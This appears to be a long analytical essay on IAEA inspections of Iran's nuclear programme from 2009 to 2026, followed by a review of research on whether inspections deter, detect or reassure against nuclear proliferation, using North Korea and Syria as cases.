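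In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA about a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. A few days later the American, British and French leaders announced that they had known about it for some time. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, far too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for a bomb. Iran said it had returned to the 180-day rule in 2007 and so had declared the plant early. The IAEA replied that Iran had accepted a stricter rule in 2003, which requires a state to report a new plant as soon as it decides to build one, and that Iran could not drop that rule on its own. Fordow was the best evidence Western governments had before 2015 that Iran would hide a plant if it could.

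### What inspectors could see under the 2015 agreement

By 2013 sanctions had roughly halved Iran's oil exports, while Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges. In July 2015 it reached an agreement with the five nuclear-weapon states, Germany and the European Union, called the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. The agreement took effect in January 2016. It limited what Iran could make as well as opening more of the industry to inspectors, and most of its terms had an end date:

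| Commitment | Planned end |
|---|---|
| At most 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium, all of the oldest type | 2026 |
| Enrichment to no more than 3.67 per cent | 2031 |
| A stock of at most 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges process | 2031 |
| No enrichment at Fordow | 2031 |
| Daily access to Natanz for inspectors | 2031 |
| Monitoring of the workshops that make the main moving parts of centrifuges | 2036 |
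| Monitoring of concentrated ore from the uranium mines | 2041 |
| Additional Protocol | None, if Iran ratified it; Iran was to seek ratification by October 2023 |

A comprehensive safeguards agreement does not cover mines or centrifuge workshops. Extending inspections to them made a secret enrichment plant much harder to supply, because Iran would have had to hide the ore, the plant that turns it into hexafluoride and the centrifuges, as well as the enrichment hall. If inspectors had an independent 50% chance of noticing each of the first three, Iran would have had a one-in-eight chance of concealing all three (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). The true chances are unknown, and a government that can hide one step is probably better than average at hiding the next.

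The 24-day access procedure dealt with a gap in the Additional Protocol, which doesn't specify who decides whether a state is unable to open a building. If inspectors suspected an undeclared site and Iran's explanation didn't satisfy them, they could request entry. Iran and the IAEA then had 14 days to settle the matter. If they failed, a commission of the eight parties had seven days to decide what Iran must do, and Iran had three days to do it. Five votes were enough, so the United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could outvote Iran, Russia and China.

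Critics objected that 24 days was long enough to clean a building. Inspectors still found uranium particles at the Kalaye workshop after Iran had months to prepare it, which suggests that the delay was less of a problem for detecting uranium. It mattered more for weapons research that uses no nuclear material, because a team could remove computers and test equipment in a day and leave little for a swipe to pick up.

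Any party that thought Iran was seriously breaking the agreement could also trigger the return of the earlier UN sanctions. They would come back unless the Security Council voted within 30 days to keep them suspended. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto would restore the sanctions, and Russia or China could not use one to protect Iran. The power to bring back sanctions this way was due to lapse in October 2025.

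In exchange, the Security Council suspended its sanctions, the European Union resumed buying Iranian oil, and the United States stopped penalising foreign companies for most trade with Iran. Iran could also use tens of billions of dollars that foreign banks had frozen. Iran received much more than other countries had for opening their industries to inspectors, but it also accepted far more limits.

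The end dates for the limits were the most disputed part of the deal. American officials estimated that the limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. That time would shrink again as the limits expired, so opponents concluded that Iran only had to wait. But the inspections would have lasted longer than the limits, and no Iranian government was likely to give up enrichment permanently when the NPT allowed other members to enrich.

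### The American exit and the cuts of 2021

President Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the 2015 agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Trump objected to the agreement's end dates and its lack of limits on Iran's missiles. He also pointed to an archive of Iranian weapons research that Israeli agents had taken from a Tehran warehouse that January. The archive was good evidence that Iran had lied about its work before 2004, but it did not show that Iran was enriching more than the agreement allowed.

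Iran kept within the limits for another year and then exceeded them in steps, while inspectors continued monitoring. The IAEA also used the archive to identify places Iran had never declared, and samples from some of them contained uranium. In 2020 Iran refused for months to let inspectors into two more such places. By then the Europeans had only four votes on the commission without the United States, too few to force a decision through the 24-day procedure, so the IAEA had to negotiate. Crisis Group quotes Rafael Grossi, the agency's Director General, as reporting in September that inspectors had taken samples at the first site, after an agreement on 26 August, and would visit the second later that month.

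In November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist whom Western governments regarded as the former head of Iran's weapons work. Iran blamed Israel, and its parliament responded with a law that ordered more enrichment and, unless sanctions were lifted, an end to the extra inspections. On 23 February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, the stricter reporting rule and the monitoring measures at its centrifuge workshops. In April it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent.

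The IAEA's cameras ran for a time after that, but Iran kept the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed 27 of the cameras. Inspectors could still count the centrifuges installed at declared plants but not the ones Iran was making, so they could not tell whether it was storing some for a plant elsewhere.

Routine IAEA inspections of Iran's declared plants continued until June 2025, although UN News' *Iran's uranium stockpile grows following three years of denied access* (2024) gives the impression that Iran had shut the agency out of the country since 2021. But Iran had withdrawn its acceptance of several experienced inspectors, which its safeguards agreement allows it to do without giving a reason, and by June 2024 it had not reinstated them.

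The American exit made all this easier for Iran to justify. Iran had accepted inspections and limits in exchange for sanctions relief, which the United States then withdrew. That argument applies to the extra access, which was part of the deal, but not to the uranium at undeclared sites, which Iran had to explain under its 1974 safeguards agreement with or without sanctions relief.

### The finding of June 2025 and the first strikes

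In November 2024 the IAEA's Board asked for a full assessment of the undeclared sites, and the agency delivered it the following May in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025). The United States, Britain, France and Germany then proposed a resolution against Iran. They complained in a joint statement, included in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), that questions about the sites had been open for more than six years.

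On 12 June 2025 the Board found, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, that Iran's failures to co-operate since 2019 breached its safeguards agreement. It did not find that Iran was making a bomb, and Grossi said a few days later that the agency had no proof of a systematic effort to make one. Iran responded to the vote by declaring a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and agreed to let inspectors visit it the next day.

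They never went, because Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June. The United States joined on 22 June, attacking Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, and the fighting ended two days later. Israel must have planned the operation long before the Board voted, so the finding is unlikely to have caused it. But the attack followed the vote so closely that many Iranians saw the inspectors' work as preparation for it.

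Israel had also destroyed a reactor under IAEA safeguards in 1981, at Tuwaitha in Iraq. Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret. IAEA members later declared at their General Conference that an armed attack on a peaceful nuclear plant violates the UN Charter and the agency's Statute. Grossi reminded the Board of this on 13 June 2025, but did not condemn Israel in the direct terms Iran wanted. A year later, he called an attack on any nuclear facility "unacceptable, a no-go, taboo" (IAEA, 2026).

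The inspectors stopped work for safety reasons when the bombing started, and by the end of June the agency had decided to withdraw them all from Iran. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending co-operation with the agency. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) attributes the law to the agency's failure to condemn the attacks and to concerns about safety.

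### The Cairo arrangement and the return of UN sanctions

Grossi and Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, signed an arrangement in Cairo on 9 September 2025. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) sets out the terms. Iran would report on the bombed plants and the uranium in them as soon as it could. The IAEA would keep giving notice before visiting undamaged plants, and the two sides would work out suitable methods for each plant.

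Britain, France and Germany had already begun the 30-day process for restoring UN sanctions, shortly before their power to do so lapsed. Six Security Council resolutions, which include an order to stop all enrichment, came back into force on 28 September. Iran, Russia and China deny that the restoration was valid. Iranian officials announced that the Cairo arrangement was over, but Iran did not formally cancel it, and it admitted inspectors to some undamaged plants that autumn.

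On 20 November, the Board voted 19 to 3, with 12 abstentions, to demand full information about the uranium. Iran told Grossi the same day that the arrangement had formally ended. Araghchi said the resolution had "disrupted the process of interactions and cooperation" (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). By then, Iran had taken no steps to supply the report it had promised on the bombed plants.

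### Which plants inspectors visited

News reports disagree about how much access remained. According to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026), the Bushehr power station is the only facility inspected "since last June". If this means June 2025, the IAEA's own reports contradict it. The most useful is the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, which records that inspectors had by then seen every undamaged facility but one. Together with the reports before and after it, it gives this picture of Iran's 22 declared facilities:

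| Facilities | Visits after the strikes of June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Three units at the Bushehr power station | From August 2025; again in June and September 2026 |
| Four reactors and laboratories in Tehran | Autumn 2025 |
| Four research reactors at Isfahan | Between November 2025 and January 2026 |
| Waste store at Karaj | 15 February 2026 |
| Karun power station, in early construction and without nuclear material | None |
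| Seven bombed plants that had held nuclear material, and a bombed reactor that had held none | None |
| Isfahan Fuel Enrichment Plant | None, before or after the strikes |

Inspectors visited 12 of the 13 undamaged facilities between August 2025 and February 2026. They also saw a small store of nuclear material in Tehran, which Iran lists separately. Since the war began on 28 February 2026, they have visited only Bushehr. The Associated Press statement is right if it refers to the period since June 2026.

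The visits Iran allowed were useful, but they covered little of what worried other governments. Inspectors could visit Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel enriched to 4.5 per cent, but not the plants where the uranium enriched to 60 per cent had been.

### The war of 2026 and the June accord

The IAEA pressed Iran again in January and February 2026. In satellite images, it had seen regular traffic around the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent. Iran answered that the attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that removing the threats would make more co-operation possible. Grossi replied that Iran could not make its legal duties depend on the threats being removed.

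Grossi also went to Geneva to advise American and Iranian negotiators on how to verify an agreement. The negotiators met on 17 and 26 February, and technical talks were to follow in Vienna the next week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran, killing the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. They had also attacked during negotiations in June 2025, two days before the next round was due. Iranian leaders could reasonably suspect that negotiating gave them no protection.

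During the fighting, Iran reported attacks on its nuclear sites at Natanz and Bushehr and on its heavy-water plant. Satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire on 8 April. The dispute over the attacks contributed to the failure of the NPT review conference in May.

On 10 June 2026 the IAEA Board voted 21 to 3, with 10 abstentions, to demand that Iran account for its uranium and give inspectors whatever access they needed to verify its account. The resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), repeated the June 2025 finding and stated that Iran could not suspend its safeguards agreement unilaterally.

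A week later the American and Iranian presidents signed the *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026). They declared the war over and gave negotiators an extendable 60 days to agree on a final deal. Iran repeated its promise not to develop nuclear weapons. At a minimum, its enriched uranium would undergo "down blending on site" (mixing with less enriched uranium) under IAEA supervision. The United States would end all its sanctions on a schedule to be agreed and let Iran sell oil in the meantime.

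Down-blending would have diluted the most dangerous material and helped inspectors count it, since they would have had to measure each container before it was mixed. Diluting 440.9 kg from 60 to 5 per cent takes about 5.7 tonnes of natural uranium. Iran could later enrich the mixture again, but that would take a working plant and much more time than starting from 60 per cent.

The memorandum left open when inspectors would return, and within days the parties disagreed about the timing. Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, reports that US Vice President JD Vance promised talks about inspections that week, and Grossi said they "will indeed take place". Iran's deputy foreign minister said there was no plan for access to the bombed plants before a final agreement. The ceasefire broke down about two weeks after the accord. The United States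 accused Iran of sending drones against two ships and retaliated, while Iran accused the United States of breaking the accord.

### The report to the Security Council

The Board had put off its required report to the Security Council since June 2025, to give Iran time to co-operate. On 9 September 2026 it voted 23 to 3 to make the report, with Russia, China and Niger against and eight members abstaining. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), the United States had destroyed five Iranian oil tankers that week and Iran had struck American targets in Jordan.

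The report had much less effect than the one in 2006. Russia and China could now veto any new measure, and the old sanctions were already back, according to the governments that had restored them. At the Council in October, Grossi urged Iran to grant immediate access (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). Iran's president had said in September that his country would accept verification as part of a wider agreement, but the negotiations had stalled.

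At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026). Inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter and had still not seen any of the bombed plants.

### The uranium that nobody has checked

The main worry is 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report to the Board dated 4 June, gives this as an estimate for 13 June 2025. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg, and the agency estimated the other 8 kg from how fast the plants had been running.

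A stock of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent contains about 265 kg of uranium-235 (440.9 × 0.6). The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235, so the stock amounts to just over ten significant quantities. This is why Iran is often said to have enough material for ten bombs, though it would still have to turn the uranium into weapons.

Uranium enriched to 60 per cent has already undergone most of the enrichment needed to reach 90 per cent. An operator who starts with 1,000 atoms of natural uranium and loses no uranium-235 removes about 988 atoms to reach 60 per cent, and only about four more to reach 90 per cent. Davenport notes that a bomb could technically be made directly from 60 per cent uranium but would be large and unwieldy, so Iran would more probably enrich the uranium further.

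Iran would need working centrifuges for that, and the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been running. Iranian officials say enrichment has stopped, but the IAEA can't confirm this. It lost access to the workshops in 2021 and hasn't known since then how many centrifuges Iran has. It has also never seen the new plant at Isfahan. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnels there, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but the agency hasn't confirmed the location and doesn't know whether the plant contains any uranium.

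Inspectors lost continuity of knowledge over this uranium when the bombing started, and a visit to Bushehr does not restore it. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of such material within one month, but by mid-November 2026 it had been unable to check this uranium for 17 months.

None of this shows that Iran has moved the uranium to a secret plant. Some or all of it may be in the tunnels where inspectors last knew it to be, or under rubble. The vehicles at Isfahan could have been there for repairs or to take something away.

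### Threats, leaks and the duty to report

Iran's ambassador to the IAEA made the country's fullest legal case in a speech on 9 September 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (Najafi, 2026). Najafi argued that war had made safe access to the bombed plants "materially impossible", and that international law lets a state suspend a treaty duty when unforeseen events prevent the state from fulfilling it. He blamed the attackers for the loss of continuity of knowledge, and said that the agency itself had "unilaterally" stopped its inspections.

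Najafi's argument that Iran was simply unable to perform its obligations is strong for the days when bombs were falling, but nobody expected inspectors to work then. Iran had agreed when the agency stopped work in June 2025, as the IAEA (2025) reported that September. Iran also admitted inspectors to Bushehr in June 2026, after attacks on that site and without a settled peace. The law of July 2025 ordered a suspension of co-operation, which is hard to reconcile with Najafi's claim that Iran had never suspended its obligations.

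Danger to inspectors also can't explain why Iran sent no information. The agency asked for a written report on the bombed plants, and providing one would have put no inspector at risk. For the unvisited plant at Isfahan, the agency offered to examine the design at the Iranian atomic energy organisation's offices in Tehran, but Iran did not take up the offer.

Iran's better reason for withholding the information is that its enemies might obtain it. The agency's reports go to member governments, including the United States, and journalists often see the confidential ones on the day they come out. In November 2025 the Board asked Grossi to include the "locations" of Iran's enriched uranium in reports that also go to the Security Council. A government that expects more air strikes has good reason to withhold such a list. In November 2026 Iran complained about an American reward of up to $20 million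 for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the agency to protect what it learned.

Iranian officials have also accused the agency of helping to kill their scientists. After a bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, an official at Natanz, in January 2012, an Iranian diplomat said Ahmadi Roshan had recently met IAEA inspectors. In June 2025 Iranian media claimed that captured Israeli documents showed the agency handing over scientists' names. No public evidence confirms this. Israel has its own spies in Iran, who took Iran's nuclear archive in 2018 without help from inspectors, and the main plants that were bombed had been visible on satellite images for years. But American agents used the inspections of Iraq in the 1990s to spy, so Iran's suspicion has a precedent.

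The Board could reduce this risk without giving up verification by letting the agency report how much uranium it had counted without disclosing where. Staff could still leak the locations, but this would remove the most obvious route by which a target list could reach an attacker. The agency has encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures", which would allow for such an arrangement.

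The Western governments base their case on legal duty and on Iran's record. Their joint statement, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), says that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances. It also repeats the IAEA's view that no technical or nuclear safety reason now keeps inspectors out of the bombed plants. That may be true of the buildings, but it doesn't address Iran's fear of another attack. One of the four governments behind the statement had carried out two such attacks, and its president was publicly threatening more.

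Their argument from past conduct is stronger, because Iran's concealment began long before the first strike. Najafi pointed out that the agency has never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of nuclear material in Iran, and that the Board closed its earlier investigation in 2015. But diversion means taking declared material, and the agency's complaint was about uranium that Iran had never declared. The samples that reopened the investigation were taken after the Board closed it. The Board can also act without proof of diversion.

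The blame therefore differs from one loss to another. Iran alone is responsible for failing to explain the undeclared uranium. It ended the extra monitoring in 2021, after the United States had stopped providing sanctions relief in return. Israel and the United States interrupted the checks on the 60 per cent uranium, and Iran has since prevented the agency from resuming them. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, quotes Najafi as saying that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect. He is right about how the interruption began, but wrong about why Iran has supplied no written report since.

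Iran remains in the NPT, unlike North Korea, and told the IAEA in November 2026 that it would resume full safeguards once conditions allowed. If inspectors return, they will have to find the uranium, some of which may be in collapsed tunnels, then weigh and sample it again. If they could not account for a tenth of it, about 26 kg of uranium-235 would be missing, slightly more than one significant quantity. A gap of that size could easily result from burst containers and buried equipment, or from the government having hidden enough uranium for a bomb.

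## How researchers have tested whether inspections prevent weapons, 2005 to 2026

Inspections could keep a country from getting the bomb in several ways. Inspectors might detect a secret programme early enough for other governments to stop it. Fear of detection might deter a government from starting one. A country that knows inspectors are watching its neighbours might also feel less need for a bomb. Most statistical research has used a cruder test, comparing how often NPT members and other countries seek nuclear weapons.

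On the raw numbers, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) looks effective. Only four countries have never joined, and three of them (Israel, India and Pakistan) have nuclear weapons. *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions* (Kaplow, 2014) counts 16 countries, besides the five nuclear-weapon states, that had a weapons programme at some time between 1968 and 2010. Nine of them belonged to the NPT for at least part of that time. Only one of the nine, North Korea, built a bomb, and it announced its withdrawal from the treaty before testing one.

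### Why low numbers among members prove little

Countries choose whether to join the treaty, and those that don't want a bomb have the least reason to refuse, which creates what statisticians call selection bias. Suppose 80 countries out of 100 don't want nuclear weapons, and all 80 join. The other 20 are tempted, and half of them join. If half of the tempted countries in each group start a weapons programme, there will be five programmes among the 90 members and five among the ten non-members. The rate is about 6 per cent inside the treaty and 50 per cent outside it, although the treaty has changed nobody's behaviour.

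*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an analysis from the American research institute CSIS, describes how the treaty's members may differ. Some governments never wanted a bomb. Others did, but joined because of pressure from allies or the offer of nuclear technology, and then found that inspectors made it harder to build one. A new government may inherit a promise it would never have made, and be unable to expel the inspectors without revealing its plans. All these governments have a reason to say they don't want a bomb, so researchers can't tell them apart by what they say.

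Researchers cannot run an experiment that assigns countries to the treaty at random, so they rely on historical records, which are thin. Weapons programmes are secret, and experts disagree about when some of them began and ended. There are so few cases that dating two or three of them differently can change a study's result. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reviewed 13 statistical studies in 2016. Six linked the treaty to less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

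### Comparing similar countries

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to reduce the bias by comparing pairs of country-years, each covering one country in one year. The country-years in a pair were alike on the factors they could measure, including how likely the country was to ratify the NPT, but one country had joined the treaty and the other had not. They estimated that a non-member had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, against 1.14 per cent for a member.

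That is a large effect, but the method can match countries only on what researchers can observe, and a government that secretly wants a bomb may look just like one that doesn't. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be very powerful to reverse their result, but a leader's private wish for a bomb could well be that powerful. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer available, yet suspects that the question may have no statistical answer.

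The study also measures the effect of treaty membership, which involves much more than inspection. A member makes a public promise, gains access to technology and risks punishment if it cheats. Many members were hardly inspected. By Kaplow's count, only 55 per cent had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force as late as 1995, and some of those members came under the simplified rules for countries with little nuclear material. Even if the treaty did cut weapons programmes by four-fifths, inspections might account for only a small part of the reduction.

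### Whether cheating spreads

Kaplow's working paper comes closer to testing inspection itself. It starts from the idea that most governments will give up the bomb only if others do too. Some direct evidence for this comes from 1962, when the UN Secretary-General asked governments what it would take for them to renounce nuclear weapons. Most of the 62 that replied said their neighbours would have to do the same. If governments think this way, news of cheating should lead to more cheating, and a good record of compliance should encourage restraint.

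To test this, Kaplow used data on NPT members from 1968 to 2010, excluding the five nuclear-weapon states. The simplest model covered 5,662 country-years and the fullest 4,774. For each year, Kaplow calculated the change in the number of members with weapons programmes over the previous three years. When that figure was higher by one, the odds that a given member had a programme were roughly twice as high, after controlling for factors such as wars, wealth and nuclear-armed rivals.

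Most countries were so unlikely to seek a bomb that the treaty's record made almost no practical difference to them. But for a country with the typical characteristics of a violator, a change from a slightly improving record to a slightly worsening one was associated with a rise of about 25 percentage points in the probability of a weapons programme. The record had no clear effect when few members were under full inspections, and began to matter when about a quarter of them were. This makes sense, because governments learn little from an absence of reported cheating if nobody is able to find it.

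Governments may not have known about programmes that researchers identified decades later, so Kaplow reran the analysis on the assumption that poorer countries, or those without a nuclear-armed ally, learned of a programme only after five years. The result held. It might also have reflected fear of one dangerous neighbour and had nothing to do with the treaty, so Kaplow counted only violators in other parts of the world, and the result held again. This second test also helps with a flaw in the main measure, which counts a country that starts a programme as one of the violators and so creates part of the correlation.

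The evidence on inspection is weaker than the evidence on the spread of cheating. Kaplow found that members were less likely to seek weapons when a larger share of all members had full safeguards agreements. But that share is the same for every country in a given year, so the test compares periods rather than inspected and uninspected countries. The data cover thousands of country-years but contain only 43 yearly values of the share. Over those years the Cold War ended and suppliers tightened their export rules, and either change could have produced the same pattern.

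The size of the estimate is another reason for doubt. In Kaplow's model with the full set of controls, each extra percentage point of members under full inspections is associated with a drop of about a third in the odds of a weapons programme. Ten extra points would cut the odds by 99 per cent, which is hard to believe. The share of members under the simplified rules has nearly as large an effect in the opposite direction, and the two shares are closely correlated. If both rise by one point, the odds fall by only about 5 per cent. The model probably can't separate the effect of inspections from the effects of everything else that was changing.

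*Compliance* (Kaplow 2022), a chapter of a later book, keeps the central argument that members hold to the bargain only as long as others do. If that is right, the treaty's restraining effect can weaken. In the working paper, members were about 10 percentage points less likely than non-members to violate the treaty's rules when the record was improving, but more than 25 points more likely to seek weapons when it was getting worse. These figures involve too few countries to be taken literally, but they are a reason not to treat Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate as a fixed benefit that any country gets by signing.

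### How much access a rival can afford to give

All these studies take existing inspections as given. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman ask why governments don't agree to far more of them, even though rivals could save money by ending their arms races. They argue that the main obstacle is monitoring, which has to reveal enough to show that a country is keeping its promise, but not so much that the country becomes easier to attack.

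A simplified example shows the condition for a deal. Two rivals, A and B, would each save $10 billion by ending an arms race. B expects A to cheat if it can, and would lose $40 billion if A cheated undetected. A expects to lose $25 billion if B learns everything about its military plants, because B could then attack them more effectively. In this example, inspectors who see half the plants have a 50 per cent chance of catching A cheating and reveal half of A's secrets.

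| Share of A's plants that B can inspect | B's expected loss from undetected cheating | A's expected loss from exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $30 billion | $6.25 billion |
| 40% | $24 billion | $10 billion |
| 75% | $10 billion | $18.75 billion |
| 100% | $0 | $25 billion |

Neither side will accept an expected loss of more than the $10 billion it saves. B therefore needs to see at least 75 per cent of the plants, but A can safely show no more than 40 per cent. They will go on arming even though both would be better off if both stopped. A deal is possible only when one side needs no more access than the other can safely give.

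Both sides could accept the agreement if A could shield its equipment so that each visit revealed only half as much, because inspecting 75 per cent of the plants would then cost A about $9.4 billion. Greater trust would also help. If B thought there was only a one-in-four chance that A would try to cheat, B's expected loss without any inspectors would be $10 billion, no more than it saved. Countries that trust each other can therefore manage with light inspections, while bitter enemies need deep ones but are least able to accept them.

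Only A has plants to inspect in this example, just as only one side can arm in the basic model. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results still hold when both sides can arm. They find the same trade-off in the disputes over Iraq after 1991, in the arms competition between the world wars and in the superpowers' Cold War negotiations. Iraq fits well because American agents used the inspections to spy on its military.

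The model also helps explain why inspectors got so much more access under the NPT than under most arms agreements. The locations of civilian power stations are widely known, and counting their fuel gives an attacker little help. A swipe sample is better still, because it can expose undeclared enrichment without showing how a plant is defended. The strikes on Iran made it riskier for the country to admit inspectors, because an attacker could use what the inspectors learned about its uranium.

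New technology can improve or worsen the balance between detecting violations and exposing the host's secrets. Vaynman, in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), considers how far a new device lets countries watch each other without entering, whether the host can demonstrably control what the device reveals, and how the device affects concealment. A better satellite may remove the need for some visits. A small drone inside a factory might find more violations but also collect more secrets.

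The model's weakness is that outsiders can't see how much a government really fears exposure. A country hiding a bomb programme will say that inspectors endanger its security, but so will an honest country with good reason to expect an attack. Refusals are therefore easy to explain afterwards but much harder to predict. The model is more useful for designing inspections than for judging why a government refuses one.

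### What detection achieved in North Korea

Peh and Park judge the NPT and the IAEA by whether they make cheating visible, and they think the treaty worked in North Korea. They say the treaty and the agency do this by screening countries for risk, monitoring what they do and verifying what they declare. A country's refusal to join or grant access can also be informative, although Brazil's position shows that a refusal is easy to misread.

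Peh and Park argue that detection also matters because enforcement and compliance depend on each other. Governments are more likely to comply when they expect punishment, and the countries able to punish are more willing to do so when there are few offenders. Credible information can help start this cycle by showing which country has broken the rules and reassuring the others that most have not. When the Security Council demanded in 1993 that North Korea comply, it based the demand on the IAEA Board's finding and did not need to rely on American intelligence. The finding also gave Washington grounds for the talks that led to the 1994 freeze.

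Peh and Park reconstruct this one case in detail, ending with North Korea's withdrawal in 2003. They show convincingly that inspectors found the false declaration and that other governments acted on it. A single case can't show how often inspectors miss a programme, and they missed Iraq's. Counting North Korea as a success is also risky, because an inspectorate that exposed every new bomb programme and never stopped one would do well by the same standard, but most governments support inspections because they want fewer bombs.

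### The Syrian reactor

Syria is a harder test. It belonged to the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, but no Additional Protocol. In about 2001 it began building a reactor in the desert near Dair Alzour without telling the IAEA. Israel found the reactor and bombed it in September 2007, before any inspector had visited. The United States didn't give the IAEA its intelligence on the site until April 2008.

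By the time inspectors arrived that June, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. The inspectors still found particles of processed uranium that matched nothing Syria had declared. Syria said the particles came from Israeli bombs, and refused further visits to the site and to others the IAEA thought were connected with it. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor. Its Board found Syria in breach the next month by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action.

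The case stayed open for 17 years, until Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024 after a civil war. The new government agreed in 2025 to give inspectors access, and by 2026 the IAEA was clarifying the matter with Syrian co-operation. Political change may create openings elsewhere too. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty after a change of leader or during social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible.

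IAEA inspectors went to Dair Alzour in Syria because other governments had told them about it. For six years they had not known that a reactor was under construction there. Peh and Park therefore give the agency too much credit when they list Syria among the cases it detected by its own means, on the grounds that its samples contained uranium. The inspectors' contribution was to confirm the claim independently, which mattered because many governments would have been reluctant to take America's or Israel's word for it after the false intelligence about Iraq in 2003.

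Safeguards also failed to deter Syria from building the reactor, and did not reassure Israel, which bombed it without first asking for an inspection. The risk of detection may have slowed the project or kept it smaller, but there is not enough public evidence to tell. No one can know whether inspectors would have found the reactor if it had started running.

The evidence that inspections detect cheating is stronger than the evidence that they deter it or reassure neighbours. In North Korea, South Korea and Syria, inspectors found physical evidence that contradicted what a government had said or added to what it had admitted. The evidence for detection is strongest for places that inspectors already know about. The case for deterrence rests largely on statistical comparisons that selection bias may have distorted, and on the difficulty of otherwise explaining why so few members have tried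 to cheat. The evidence for reassurance comes from Kaplow's results, the replies of 1962, and the experience of Argentina and Brazil with inspecting each other. But governments rarely record why they stay calm about a neighbour, so inspections could reassure them a great deal and leave little evidence of it.

### Alliances, sanctions and domestic politics

Many scholars give inspections a secondary role in preventing weapons. The United States promised to defend West Germany and Japan, which reduced their need for a bomb of their own. It also pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop their weapons work in the 1970s, when both depended on American protection. In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of American sanctions has been more effective than it looks. Countries that depend on the United States tend not to start a programme, so the sanctions it does impose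 fall mostly on the governments that care least about them.

The order of events supports this view in several countries. South Africa took its bombs apart before it joined the NPT. Argentina and Brazil ended their weapons efforts as military rule gave way to elected governments, and joined the treaty only in 1995 and 1998. In these countries, politicians had already decided to stop for reasons other than inspections, and inspectors verified that decision, which was valuable to the neighbours.

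Statistics can't settle how much alliances prevent proliferation, because selection bias affects those estimates too. In Kaplow's model, a country with a nuclear-armed ally had about eleven times the odds of seeking a bomb, other things being equal. A threatened country has reason to want both an ally and a bomb, so this doesn't show that alliances cause proliferation. Each extra IAEA technical assistance project related to making or processing nuclear fuel went with about 80 per cent higher odds of seeking a bomb. The help may have made a weapons programme cheaper, or governments that already wanted one may have asked for more help.

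Inspection and pressure also work together, so their effects are hard to separate. A threat to punish secret weapons work is unlikely to deter a government that expects to go undetected, and an inspector's report achieves little if nobody will act on it. American intelligence can sometimes detect such work, but it missed most of Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991.

Japan had the means to build a bomb and weighed these considerations. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, secret Japanese commissions studied the nuclear option into the early 1970s. Officials concluded that Japan was safer under American protection, and it ratified the NPT in 1976. A defence study in 1994 and 1995 rejected the bomb again, listing the possible breakdown of the non-proliferation system among several drawbacks. The treaty influenced Japan's decision, but the American guarantee probably mattered more.

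## From inspecting states to monitoring people, 2001 to 2026

Nuclear inspections restrain governments, because only governments have ever built nuclear weapons. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed, officials worried more about terrorists and cults. In 2004 the UN Security Council ordered every state to ban private groups from trying to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The order applied even to states that had signed no relevant treaty and required them to police people inside their own borders.

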